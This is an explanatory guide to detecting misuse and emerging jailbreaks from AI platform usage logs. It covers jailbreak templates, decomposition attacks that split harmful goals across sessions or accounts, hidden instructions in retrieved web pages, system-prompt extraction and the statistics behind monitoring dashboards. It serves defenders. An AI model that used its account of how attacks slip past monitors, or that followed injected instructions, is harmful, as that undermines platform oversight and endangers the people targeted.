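# Detecting unusual user behaviour and new jailbreaks on AI platforms from usage data

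## What AI platforms can see and what counts as unusual

Usage monitoring means looking for misuse and for weak points in a model's safeguards by examining the records that AI services keep of their use. A platform is a service through which people or programs use an AI model, whether the model's developer runs it, a cloud company hosts it or another business has built the model into its own product. The usage data that platforms store consists of requests, the model's responses, its calls to outside tools, account details and scores from automated safety systems. From past usage data, an analyst can estimate a baseline, the range of behaviour to expect from a user, a group or the whole platform. A departure from the baseline is an anomaly, which may or may not be misuse.

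Suppose a salesperson has used the company's AI assistant for months to tidy emails and draft proposals. One afternoon they ask it for the department's salary file, then for anything on planned redundancies. The assistant may well provide both. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's documents, shows employees only what they already have permission to view. Those permissions are often much wider than the employer realises, because somebody once opened a site to all staff, created a public link or gave a group access, and nobody has checked the settings since. Such files used to be protected because searching for them was tedious, but an assistant now does the searching. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity told John that his firm had seen many cases of AI agents revealing material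 information to employees who should not have had access to it.

Suppose that over one weekend, several dozen accounts with no visible connection send a public chatbot long, unusually similar prompts. Each prompt ends with a different question that the model would normally refuse to answer, but the model answers them all in full.

### Jailbreaks, templates and payloads

The strangers have probably found, or copied, a jailbreak, which is input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Most jailbreaks that circulate combine a template, the reusable text that gets past the model's training, with a payload, the harmful request that a user places inside it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write a malicious prompt as *e* ∥ *p*, an "exploit" (their word for the template) joined to a payload. Some of their examples came from JailbreakChat, a website of 2023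 and 2024 where people posted templates with a blank for the user's own request and voted on which ones worked. A successful template could spread from one inventor to many users who understood little about why it worked.

A universal jailbreak is a template that works with almost any payload. A single-use jailbreak suits one request, so it takes more effort each time and is of little use to anyone else. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal. But their evidence comes largely from places where people share prompts, and single-use jailbreaks would rarely turn up there.

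Templates help defenders because they are repeated across conversations. The payloads in the weekend wave might concern drugs, weapons and fraud, so an analyst who sorted the traffic by subject would split it into three categories. Sorting by template would put it in one cluster, a group of conversations that resemble one another by some measure. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to link related activity in different accounts. Testers spent two months trying to defeat it. The monitor turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks as well, because the testers reused variants of the same attack from one account to the next.

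### Anomalies and violations

The salesperson may have done nothing wrong. If a manager has just assigned this employee to a pay review, the project requires salary files, and the sudden change in behaviour is real but harmless. Harmless activity can also look suspicious on developers' own services. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for businesses that use its models, warns that the company's systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

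Misuse can also look ordinary. Brown and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in 2025. Attackers used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets around the world. A separate program split the operation into small tasks that resembled the defensive work security professionals request every day, such as mapping a system or checking that login details were valid. Anthropic identified the operation later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

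How unusual behaviour is and how harmful it is are therefore separate measurements. A platform that uses one in place of the other will accuse the pay reviewer and miss the spies.

### Three levels of judgement

A platform can judge behaviour in a single exchange, in one account over time, or across the whole population of accounts.

A safety classifier is a model that scores the text of a single message or exchange for harm. Only this level of monitoring shows exactly what a user asked for and whether the model complied, and scoring is quick enough to stop an answer before it reaches the user. However, the score does not account for anything that happened earlier. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested detectors on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous requests. Its examples contain three to thirteen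 requests, with a median of seven, and no single request achieves the goal alone.

An account's history shows the sequence of its requests. To use it, the platform needs a monitor, a system that scores a longer record, such as a whole conversation or months of activity. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes watching for safety scores that worsen from one turn of a conversation to the next, and for users whose consumption climbs well above the baseline without a matching rise in completed tasks. History also helps to expose stolen accounts, because a thief's requests may be unremarkable individually but very different from the owner's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the theft of business customers' credentials as hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal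 behaviour. But a new account has no history, and an attacker with many accounts may leave little in each.

A platform can tell that many accounts are doing related things only by looking across all of its accounts. Brown and colleagues tested how much a monitor misses without that view. They had one model break difficult cybersecurity exercises into pieces and hand them to other models without revealing the overall aim. When all the pieces were in one conversation, a standard monitor caught essentially every attack and flagged few harmless sessions. When the pieces were in separate contexts, as they would be in separate accounts, the same monitor caught about a fifth of the attacks. The monitor ran on a small, older model, so a stronger one might catch more, but the drop is steep, and the two conditions differed in how the work was divided, not in the monitor.

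The population view has a cost of its own, since one person's misconduct disappears in the total. The two opening cases look quite different from one level to the next:

| Level | The request for salary files | The wave of similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | A polite request for a file that the employee has permission to open | A long, odd prompt, then a full answer to a question the model normally refuses |
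| One account over time | The first interest in pay data after months of sales work | Often a new account, with little history for comparison |
| All accounts | No visible trace, unless the analyst compares people in the same role | Dozens of unconnected accounts that share a template |

### Who can see what

The two cases would probably also be noticed by different organisations. The developer that trained a model, the cloud host that runs it for customers and the company that deploys it to staff or the public may each keep usage data, and each sees only part of the activity.

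A developer that serves its model directly can compare traffic across all its customers, which gives it a good chance of noticing a new jailbreak as it spreads. It knows much less about individuals. A business that builds a product on the model may send every user's requests through one account, and the developer then cannot tell one heavy misuser from a thousand curious people. OpenAI asks such businesses to attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends creating the code by hashing an email address or internal user name, which turns it into a string of characters that does not show the original. The identifiers are optional, but if a business omits them and suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation. With identifiers, it can suspend only the user involved, after human review and warnings.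 Even with an identifier, the developer cannot know facts about the user such as whether they work in payroll.

When customers reach the model through a cloud host, the stored text often stays with the host. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes what it stores:

- For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers.
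- For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days.

It shares neither with the developers. The difference between the two rules matters for detecting new jailbreaks, because an analyst who has only flagged traffic cannot search past traffic for a template that the classifier missed. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models in its Foundry service, likewise does not share customers' prompts with OpenAI.

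A host can compare many customers, and often several developers' models, but it also needs information from the deploying company to tell individual users apart. When Microsoft introduced a report on potentially abusive end users, the analysis worked only for customers whose software sent a user code with each request. Because usage data is split between companies, a jailbreak that spreads among the customers of two hosts leaves traces in two separate data stores, and the developer, who is best placed to retrain the model, may hold neither.

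The deploying company sees the fewest users but knows the most about them, including who they are and what they are working on. It cannot see that strangers elsewhere are using the same template. Microsoft sells employers a monitoring product called Purview Insider Risk Management. The signals Microsoft lists for it include prompts to AI tools and the responses, file downloads, activity on work devices, personnel records and attempts to enter restricted areas with a badge. A ready-made policy called "Risky AI usage" scores prompts and responses that contain sensitive information, and an employer can add resignation dates to it. Microsoft has also announced detection of answers that an AI tool generates from sensitive files or sites, which is close to the salary case. None of this works by default, because an administrator has to switch on the signals and the AI policy requires a browser extension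 on each user's device.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases. Under the programme, Anthropic runs the automated analysis, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Flags go to the customer's staff, who can find out whether the flagged user has a new project.

### Blocking at once and analysing afterwards

Platforms block some requests in real time because discovering misuse later can be useless. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can get stolen data back once it has been sent. In one of their simulated conversations, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, commits at message 25 to sending a password-stealing email. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that still looked innocent, and one at message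 71 would come after the theft. An alarm is useful between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, an interval that Pramod and colleagues call the harm window.

Real-time blocking can only use the data that has arrived so far, which is too little to detect some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will succeed. Seen alone, each failure is just a request that the model refused. For this reason, since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and responses on its most capable models for 30 days by default, including for business customers for whom it previously stored nothing.

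New jailbreaks are another reason, because a classifier learns from attacks that people already know about, and the attacks change over time (drift). Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on later data without retraining it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They propose running a fast detector, which reads only the prompt and blocks known attacks before the model answers, alongside a slower monitor that also reads the response. A harmful response is evidence that a jailbreak worked, even if nobody has seen its template before.

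Some customers are still exempt from storage. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers continue to apply to all of these customers' traffic. The classifiers protect each single exchange, but the exemption leaves little text to compare across weeks or accounts. Platforms can still count suspicious activity without the text, and OpenAI can limit a user or organisation under zero retention once such activity passes its thresholds.

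Immediate and later analysis are also less distinct than they were. Brown and colleagues' monitor compares accounts while requests are arriving and passes only a few cases to a slower model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay. They tested it on simulated traffic, and its advantage over a standard monitor narrowed as harmless activity increased.

### Measuring a detector

Three measures describe how well these systems perform. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a system flags. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it falls as misuse becomes rarer, even if the other two measures stay the same.

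An "item" can be a message, a conversation, an account or a whole campaign, and the choice changes what a figure means. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, so high recall on that definition is compatible with a good deal of harm getting through first. Pramod and colleagues split recall by timing:

recall = share flagged too early + share flagged within the harm window + share flagged too late

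On decomposition attacks, monitors that scored well by the usual measures often raised their first flag outside the window. The permitted false positive rate is just as important for interpreting a result. Pramod and colleagues allow up to 10%, while Piet and colleagues report results for their detector at 0.1%. That limit is a hundred times stricter and much closer to what a platform with millions of harmless conversations a day could tolerate.

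## Recording usage and building the dashboard

A platform can calculate rates like these only from details it stored when each request came in. If it didn't record which version of the model answered, it can't compare versions later. Engineers therefore have to choose which fields to record before anyone knows what the next jailbreak will look like. Several useful fields have nothing to do with the text of the conversation.

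### What to record

A reasonable start is one record per exchange, with these fields:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Account and end-user identifier | Linking the requests of one customer, and of one person inside that customer's product |
| Time | Putting requests in order, and lining up a change with a launch or an update |
| Product and model version | Separating a change in users from a change in the model |
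| Classifier scores and classifier version | Counting flags, and recounting them when the threshold moves |
| Outcome (answered, refused by the model, blocked by a filter) | Measuring refusals and finding repeated attempts |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | Showing what an agent did as well as what it wrote |
| Documents retrieved, with sensitivity labels | Finding access to confidential material |
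| Volume, in requests and in tokens (the fragments of text that models process) | Spotting automated use and jumps in consumption |
| Payment details | Linking accounts that share a card |
| Network details, such as internet address and client software | Noticing stolen credentials |

Refusals are harder to record in the outcome field than blocked requests. When a filter blocks a request, the software often receives an error, which is easy to count, but a refusal from the model arrives as ordinary text, so the platform needs a classifier to recognise it. It is also useful to store the safety classifier's score along with the flag. If a team lowers the flagging threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, flags rise immediately, and the team needs the old scores to recalculate last month's flags at the new threshold.

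A usage log can easily fail to record which version of a model answered a request. Businesses often call a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4o", which the developer points at newer builds over time. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, ran a code-checking tool over 692 open-source projects and found such calls in 55% of them. In a sample checked by hand, 87% of the tool's warnings about these calls were correct. The name in such a project's log stays the same when the model's weights and safety filters change, so the log can't show whether a jump in refusals came from the users or from an update.

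Payment and network details are mostly useful for linking accounts and catching thieves. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises businesses to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. Microsoft's security product Defender for Cloud raises an "access anomaly" alert when the client software, address range or login method differs sharply from a resource's past pattern. According to Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, this can happen even when every request is valid.

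### Following a request through the system

Zhang and colleagues divide how an application built on a model answers a user into eight stages, from the first prompt to the delivery of the final response. The steps in between include the search for tools and documents, the model's plan and the tool calls. For each of fourteen categories of threat, they list what the application should log and at which stage.

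Zhang and colleagues borrow their approach from the teams that watch a company's computers for intrusions. Those teams assume that some attacks will succeed, so they keep enough evidence to reconstruct them. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI applications, because filters check individual inputs, outputs or actions, not how they connect across stages. In one of their examples, an assistant summarises a web page of product reviews in which someone has hidden an instruction to send a payment. The user's prompt looks innocent, and only a record of the retrieved page would explain the payment. They therefore recommend recording each document's identity, source and rank in the search results, plus a hash of the retrieved passage that would reveal later tampering.

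Several of their other requests bear directly on misuse:

- A record joining user, query and document, so that an analyst can check whether the user had permission to see what came back.
- The similarity between a new prompt and prompts that the system has already refused. Many near-duplicates suggest that someone is working towards a jailbreak.
- Rapid changes in what a session is for, such as a move from general questions to running code or reading sensitive data.
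- The arguments of tool calls and the identity behind them. If a payment tool normally handles sums below $1,000, a far larger one deserves a block and an investigation.

The paper illustrates the first item with a junior developer who asks about a project's financial risks and receives a restricted salary file because the search ignored the file's access list. The salesperson in the earlier example is a harder case because they had genuine permission and would pass a permission check. An analyst can still use the same record to count how many sensitive files each person retrieves.

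Logs can also expose sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend tracking the share of sensitive fields that the system masks before storage and monitoring who opens the logs.

This position paper contains no experiment, so it offers no evidence about which of its many signals are worth collecting. Some, such as the model's internal states or the allocation of memory on its processors, are available only to whoever runs the model. Zhang and colleagues concede that rigorous logging is infeasible for a customer who sees only inputs and outputs, and they call on cloud providers to expose more. They also expect inspection to slow applications down, so they propose running quick, fixed checks first and using a model only on risky or ambiguous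 cases.

### What operators actually get

According to official documentation, Microsoft currently splits the work between three products: filters in Foundry protect the model, Defender raises security alerts, and Purview keeps the audit trail.

For an employer, Microsoft's Copilot audit log comes close to what the salary case requires. Each record typically covers one prompt and its response, and includes a flag for a detected jailbreak attempt. For each file or email that Copilot touched, the record gives the action (such as read, create or modify), the sensitivity label, any policy that blocked access, whether the action succeeded, and whether the file seemed to contain an attack on the assistant. The version of the log for security analysts also has the time and the client's internet address.

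Microsoft's audit logs have practical limits. An investigator who wants to find everyone who reached a particular file through Copilot may have to export the results and filter them offline, since Microsoft lists accessed resources among the attributes that require this. Logs for AI tools from other companies require a pay-as-you-go plan. The logs can also be incomplete. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a repair to Copilot's records, which had been missing details, apparently including which SharePoint files users had accessed. A dashboard built on those records would have undercounted sensitive retrievals.

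A company that builds its own product on Azure gets a ready-made dashboard. According to Microsoft's July 2025 documentation, it shows the number of blocked requests, the block rate, and breakdowns by category and severity. The categories are hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, so a jailbreak that people use for fraud or malware might barely show up in these charts. The severity charts also include content that the filters flagged but did not block, so their totals will not match the blocked counts.

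A second pane lists potentially abusive users, with each user's abuse score between 0 and 1, the recent trend in that score and the proportion of their requests that were abusive. The customer has to send user codes and supply a database for the results. Microsoft advises checking other evidence before throttling or suspending anyone. It distinguishes this report, which is for the customer's use, from its own abuse monitoring.

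OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for developers, describes the "safety case" that OpenAI returns, which contains an identifier, a notice of either a warning or a deactivation, and sometimes a reason. Separate alerts cover possible accidents by agents, such as an unintended data transfer or destructive action. One field in these alerts records whether OpenAI registered a block on the request, but a positive value does not confirm that the response stopped. The operator has to check its own tool-call log to find out whether the files were sent.

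### One key for everyone

Software identifies itself to a model provider with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. Many products send every user's requests under one key. The provider then sees what looks like a single customer asking about homework, divorce law and nerve agents on the same afternoon, and it can't compare any user's requests with that user's history.

A product's owner can lose access to a model because of what its users do. OpenAI classifies requests by risk, and if a business repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the owner of an app with thousands of public users describes receiving such a warning. The app did not run a moderation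 check on every input because this adds delay, and the owner thought it might take more than 14 days to find the culprits and deploy a fix. Another developer suggested sending a code for each user with the app's requests.

End-user identifiers, such as OpenAI's hashed codes, solve most of this problem. The provider can group requests by person, and when it warns the product's developer about a code, the developer can look it up in its own records to find the user.

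For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID instead. This is weaker because a visitor can return with a new session and a clean history.

Many products reach models through an intermediary, which has to pass the user code along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that takes one code and puts it in whichever field the provider (OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic) expects. If that provider fails, the service sends the same code to the one that takes over. At OpenRouter, another intermediary, all requests from an account that lack a user code share one identity, so a provider's block on one user can affect everyone on that account.

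Microsoft recommends that applications send at least a user identifier and an internet address with each call, so that its security alerts can be traced to a person. But all the fields are optional, and a call still succeeds if a programmer misspells a field's name, so the data can go missing without anyone noticing. OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over from one interface to another, so somebody who writes text through one and makes images through another looks like two people unless the product sends the same identifier to both. OpenAI can block an individual identifier but cannot currently unblock one, and a blocked person can open a new account if the product lets them.

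Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many products omit the codes. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues' tool found the omission in only five of their 692 projects, too few for them to estimate the tool's recall. The true number is probably much higher, since the tool reads one file at a time and warns only if the same file shows signs of serving several users. An operator can easily calculate what share of its own requests carry a valid identifier.

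### The main measures

With these fields in place, a handful of ratios covers most of what a daily dashboard needs.

flag rate = flagged requests ÷ requests that the classifier scored

The denominator is the number of scored requests, not all requests. If the classifier fails for an hour, flags fall to zero, and dividing by all requests would make it look as if misuse had stopped. Dividing by scored requests leaves a gap in the chart instead. Microsoft uses a similar ratio when it tests models before release, called the "defect rate", which is the share of a test set that exceeds a chosen severity. Unlike a test set, live traffic changes in size every day.

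refusal rate = requests that the model refused ÷ requests that the model answered or refused

This ratio can rise because users ask for worse things or because a new model is more cautious. It can fall because the model has become better at recognising harmless requests or because a jailbreak works. The ratio is hard to interpret without the flag rate beside it.

retry share = refused requests that the same user soon repeats in similar form ÷ refused requests with a user identifier

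Counting retries requires definitions of "soon" and "similar". Ten minutes and a high score for similarity of meaning would be a sensible start. The definitions should then stay fixed, because changing them would make the trend meaningless. Many retries are innocent, since people rephrase a question when a model misunderstands it, so a change in the retry share is more informative than its level.

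sensitive retrievals per user = retrievals of documents labelled confidential or higher ÷ active users

The weekly average of sensitive retrievals per active user is useful for noticing that a whole department has gained access to something, but almost useless for noticing one person. In a company where 20,000 active users make 10,000 sensitive retrievals a week, an employee who suddenly collects 40 extra files raises the average only from 0.500 to 0.502. Catching that employee requires statistics for each user. The average also depends on labels, so it leaves out retrievals of a salary file that nobody labelled as sensitive.

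cluster growth = cluster's share of this week's conversations ÷ its share of last week's

Suppose a cluster of similar prompts grows from 20 conversations to 60 in a week while total traffic goes from one million to two million. The count has tripled, but the cluster's share of traffic has grown by a factor of 1.5. This growth factor can't be calculated for a new cluster, because its share last week was zero. A new template would appear as a new cluster, so the dashboard should list these separately. It should also show the number of distinct accounts, because sixty conversations could come from one tester or from sixty strangers using the same text.

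Each ratio then needs a breakdown by model version, language and product. If a new version refuses less often than the old one, the overall refusal rate will fall gradually as customers switch. A tool for security professionals will legitimately draw more flags than a recipe assistant. Changes within one language are the easiest to miss, because if a language accounts for 1% of all flags and its flags triple, the total rises by only 2%. A low flag rate may also mean that the classifier works poorly in that language.

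Breaking a total into categories produces smaller counts, which are noisier relative to their size. If flags arrive independently, a count that averages 2,000 a day will typically vary by about 45 (the square root of 2,000), or 2%, while one that averages 10 will vary by about 3, or 30%. Narrow categories therefore need longer comparison periods, perhaps a week when an hour is enough for the total.

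### When flags double after a launch

A company has one chat product, with a million requests and 2,000 flags a day. It launches a second product, and the dashboard shows daily flags climbing steeply from launch day, reaching 4,000 within a week.

Traffic has also doubled, to two million requests. The flag rate was 0.2% before the launch and is still 0.2%, so the rise in flags comes entirely from the growth in traffic. If the company had charted the rate, it would have seen no change and had no reason to call the meeting.

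That might have been a mistake too. The breakdown by product could look like this:

| | Requests per day | Flags per day | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old product, before launch | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.20% |
| Old product, after launch | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.30% |
| New product | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Both products, after launch | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.20% |

The old product's flag rate has risen by half, but the overall rate has not changed because the new product's well-behaved customers offset the increase. An extra 1,000 flags a day is far outside ordinary variation. Harmless users moving to the new product would not explain it either, because that would raise the old product's rate without adding flags. An analyst should next check whether the rise began with a new classifier version. If it did, the company can rescore a sample of the earlier traffic with the new classifier,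 if it kept the text. Otherwise, the analyst should read the extra flags.

### A sample dashboard

The alert rules below are illustrative starting points for a mid-sized platform, which would adjust them to its own baseline.

| Measure | Comparison period | Alert rule | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, by product, model version and language | Same hour and weekday in the past four weeks | Double the usual rate, with at least 50 flags | Safety analyst on duty |
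| Refusal rate, by model version | Past seven days | A change of a quarter with no release to explain it | Team responsible for the model's safeguards |
| Retry share | Past 28 days | Up by half for two days running | Jailbreak analyst |
| Sensitive retrievals per user, by department | Same weekday in the past eight weeks | Double the department's usual figure | Information security, with the owner of the files |
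| Cluster growth | Previous day and previous week | Share triples, with at least 20 accounts | Jailbreak analyst |
| High-privilege tool calls started by low-privilege users | None | Any case | Security engineer on call |
| Requests with a valid user identifier | Previous day | Below 98% | Engineers who run the product |
| Log records received ÷ records sent | Previous hour | Below 99% | Engineers who run the logging system |

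The last two rows measure the dashboard itself. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the events an application sends with those the analysis system receives, because a difference can mean loss or tampering. Without that row, analysts could mistake a broken connection for low usage.

The dashboard can also show ready-made alerts. Microsoft's Defender issues one alert for a jailbreak attempt that a filter blocked and another for an attempt that was detected but let through, either because of the customer's settings or because confidence in the detection was low. The second kind deserves more attention, although both have "medium" severity. A preview alert for unusual sensitive data in a model's responses does not trigger on new resources for a time, because there is no history for comparison. Companies will probably need to change some severities. Microsoft rates access through Tor, a network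 that hides users' addresses, as "high" while acknowledging its legitimate uses, and rates an abnormal tool call as "low". The opposite order would make more sense for a business whose agent can issue refunds.

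## Flagging a user whose behaviour suddenly changes

An employee who suddenly collects 40 extra sensitive files barely affects a company-wide average, so to notice that person, you have to compare them with their own past. The procedure has six steps: choose a measure, build the user's baseline, score how far the user departs from it, compare the user with peers, add context, and decide whether to raise an alert.

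The measure should be closely tied to the harm. An employer worried about leaks through its AI assistant learns more from the number of sensitive files the assistant opens for each person than from the number of prompts, which rises whenever someone has a busy week. Using few measures also helps, because each one adds false alarms. If each measure's test goes off by chance for one user in a thousand each day, a company with 20,000 users gets 20 false alarms a day from one measure and 320 from sixteen.

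A sensible starting baseline covers four to eight weeks of working days. The analyst should leave out the days under test, because an extreme day would raise the average used to judge it. The baseline should also account for how activity varies by hour. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees and planted attacks in its logs. Detectors with a workable number of false alarms missed large data thefts that appeared in only one log. Canale then added baselines for each hour of the day, which found 29 of 39 such cases without any extra false alarms. Baselines without hourly adjustment raised alerts about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 sudden jumps in data copying. Canale designed this fix after seeing that the earlier detectors missed these thefts, so 29 out of 39 is probably a best case.

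### Four tests for a change

Suppose a user opens four sensitive files a day on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of two. One day they open 22. The z-score expresses the jump in standard deviations:

z = (today's count − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation = (22 − 4) ÷ 2 = 9

A common starting threshold is a score of 3. If daily counts followed a bell curve, a user whose behaviour had not changed would exceed it about once in 740 days. Real counts have more extreme days than a bell curve, so false alarms are more frequent, but a score of 9 is still very unusual.

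One strange day in the baseline can ruin a z-score. Take ten days with counts of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40, where the 40 came from an audit. The average is 7.6 and the standard deviation 11.4, so a new day with 22 files scores only 1.3. A robust z-score replaces the average with the median, or middle value. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the daily distances from the median:

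robust z = (today's count − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Here the median is 4 and the MAD is 1, so a day with 22 files scores 12.1. But if more than half of the days have the same count, the MAD is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

That happens with rare events. Someone who opens a board paper about once a week has a count of zero on most days. The Poisson test suits such counts, because it gives the probability of at least k events in a day from a user who averages λ a day:

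P(k or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

If events average 0.2 a day, the Poisson probability of three or more on the same day is 0.0011, or about once in 870 days. The ordinary z-score for three events is 6.3, which on a bell curve would happen once in billions of days, so the z-score badly exaggerates how surprising a small cluster of rare events is. The Poisson test assumes that events happen independently, but a single question to an AI assistant can pull in five files at once. Counting the questions that touched a sensitive file, instead of the files, removes most of this problem.

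All three tests judge one day at a time, so they miss slow change. Suppose the user goes from four files a day to six and stays there. Each day's z-score is (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1, which would never raise an alert. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses:

today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + today's count − usual average − slack)

The slack allows for ordinary variation. With a slack of 1 and an alert threshold of 8, each six-file day adds 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 to the sum, which reaches the threshold on the eighth day. An ordinary four-file day subtracts 1.

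A CUSUM this sensitive would raise too many false alarms at a big company. If the data follow a bell curve, the sum for a user whose behaviour hasn't changed would reach 8 about once in 340 days, so 20,000 users would produce around 60 false alarms a day. A threshold of 12 would cut that to about eight a day but delay the alert on the slow rise by four days. The usual average also has to stay fixed while the sum builds up. If it were updated every day, six files would gradually become the new normal.

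### Peers and context

A z-score of 9 is good evidence that the user's behaviour has changed, but the reason may be ordinary. If the user works in finance and the quarter ends today, colleagues may be just as busy. If they average 18 files today, with a standard deviation of 5, the user's z-score relative to them is (22 − 18) ÷ 5 = 0.8, which is unremarkable. The colleagues' figures have to come from the same day as the user's, because everyone in finance would look suspicious at quarter end if compared with the colleagues' average for the whole year.

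A user's job is a reasonable basis for choosing peers to compare them with. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft's analysis of about 5.5 million Copilot Chat sessions, found that some kinds of use were common across jobs while others were specific to an occupation. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, simulates a company with a separate average and standard deviation for each role. The company's compliance analysts routinely read files in bulk, which can look just like data theft.

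Peer comparison can also hide a real theft that happens during a busy period. A low peer score should therefore lower an alert's priority, but the analyst should still check which files the person opened. Peer comparison doesn't help with the salesperson who asked about salaries. Nobody else in sales opens pay data, so the request looks odd against both baselines, and only the pay review explains it.

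Other useful context includes a change of role, a resignation date, a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, and whatever the user did with the files afterwards. A platform can combine several weak signals into one score. In Canale's simulation, each new signal raised a user's risk, r, as follows:

new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w), where w = s ÷ (1 + f/10)

Here s is the strength of the signal, from 0 to 1, and f is how many times a day its rule goes off. Suppose an unusual file count has a strength of 0.9 and its rule goes off five times a day, so w is 0.6. An unfamiliar device has a strength of 0.8, but its rule goes off 30 times a day, so w is only 0.2. Together they give a risk of 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, just under the 0.7 at which the simulated system could raise an alert. Compared with a milder discount for common signals, this formula cut false alarms from 290 a day to 30, with the same recall.

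In that system, the risk score halved every six hours. Canale found that lengthening the half-life from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from about 10 a day to 120. A score that fades so quickly can't catch a slow rise, so it makes sense to run a separate CUSUM for that.

The alert should put the evidence in one place for the reviewer. A reviewer could probably close the finance employee's alert in a minute if it showed 22 sensitive files against the employee's usual 4 (z = 9), an average of 18 among finance colleagues that day, no resignation date, and no files sent outside the company.

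### Signs that a user is drawing unusual behaviour from the model

Jailbreaks are easier to see in how the model responds to a particular user than in file counts. The dashboard's refusal rate covers the whole platform, but an analyst can also track refusals for each account.

One sign is that a user keeps rewording a request after it is refused. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a corporate travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email, supposedly to test security. After several refusals, the employee gradually steers the assistant towards malicious content.

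To count rewordings, a platform must recognise two versions of the same request. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied how people revise requests for stories in WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations with ChatGPT. They split the opening of each prompt into overlapping runs of three tokens and linked two prompts if the shared runs made up at least half of all the distinct runs in the pair. On a sample of 100 pairs, the results agreed perfectly with human judgement. In 94% of cases, the revised prompt was in a different conversation from the version it was based on. Storywriters may start new chats more often than other users, but a platform that looks for retries only within one conversation could miss many of them. Matching by shared wording also misses requests that a user has completely rewritten. Finding those requires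 comparing meaning.

Most people who retry are probably harmless. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 17% of prompts after a refusal repeated the same text, but so did 8% of prompts after other replies. In a survey with 95 valid responses, reported in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 66.3% of respondents recalled being refused a request they considered legitimate. Successful workarounds seem to be much rarer. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined WildChat conversations in which a model refused to write code when the researchers reran the prompts. An automated search found possible workarounds in 99 of 1,085 conversations (9%) in one category of refusal and 29 of 533 (5%) in another.

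Counting retries also misses people who arrive with a finished jailbreak template. In Deshmukh and colleagues' data, 83% of first jailbreak prompts came at the start of a series of related prompts, not after a refusal. Retry counts are therefore good for finding people who are still experimenting, but finding those who copied a working jailbreak requires checking the model's answers.

Flagged outputs are rare enough for the Poisson test. If an account averages one every 50 days, three in one day would happen by chance about once in 760,000 days. A refusal followed by a reworded request and then a flagged answer is a more specific pattern than any of the three alone, and deserves attention even if it happens only once.

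Another sign is a user's interest in the system instructions, the hidden text a developer uses to tell the model how to behave in a product. Microsoft's Defender has preview alerts for prompts that resemble reconnaissance and for attempts to extract an agent's instructions. Microsoft rates both "low" but notes that such prompts may come before a jailbreak. A low rating makes sense for a single attempt, because many people are just curious. An operator can check whether an attempt succeeded by searching the response for passages from the instructions. If the same account then receives flagged outputs within an hour, the combination should rank much higher.

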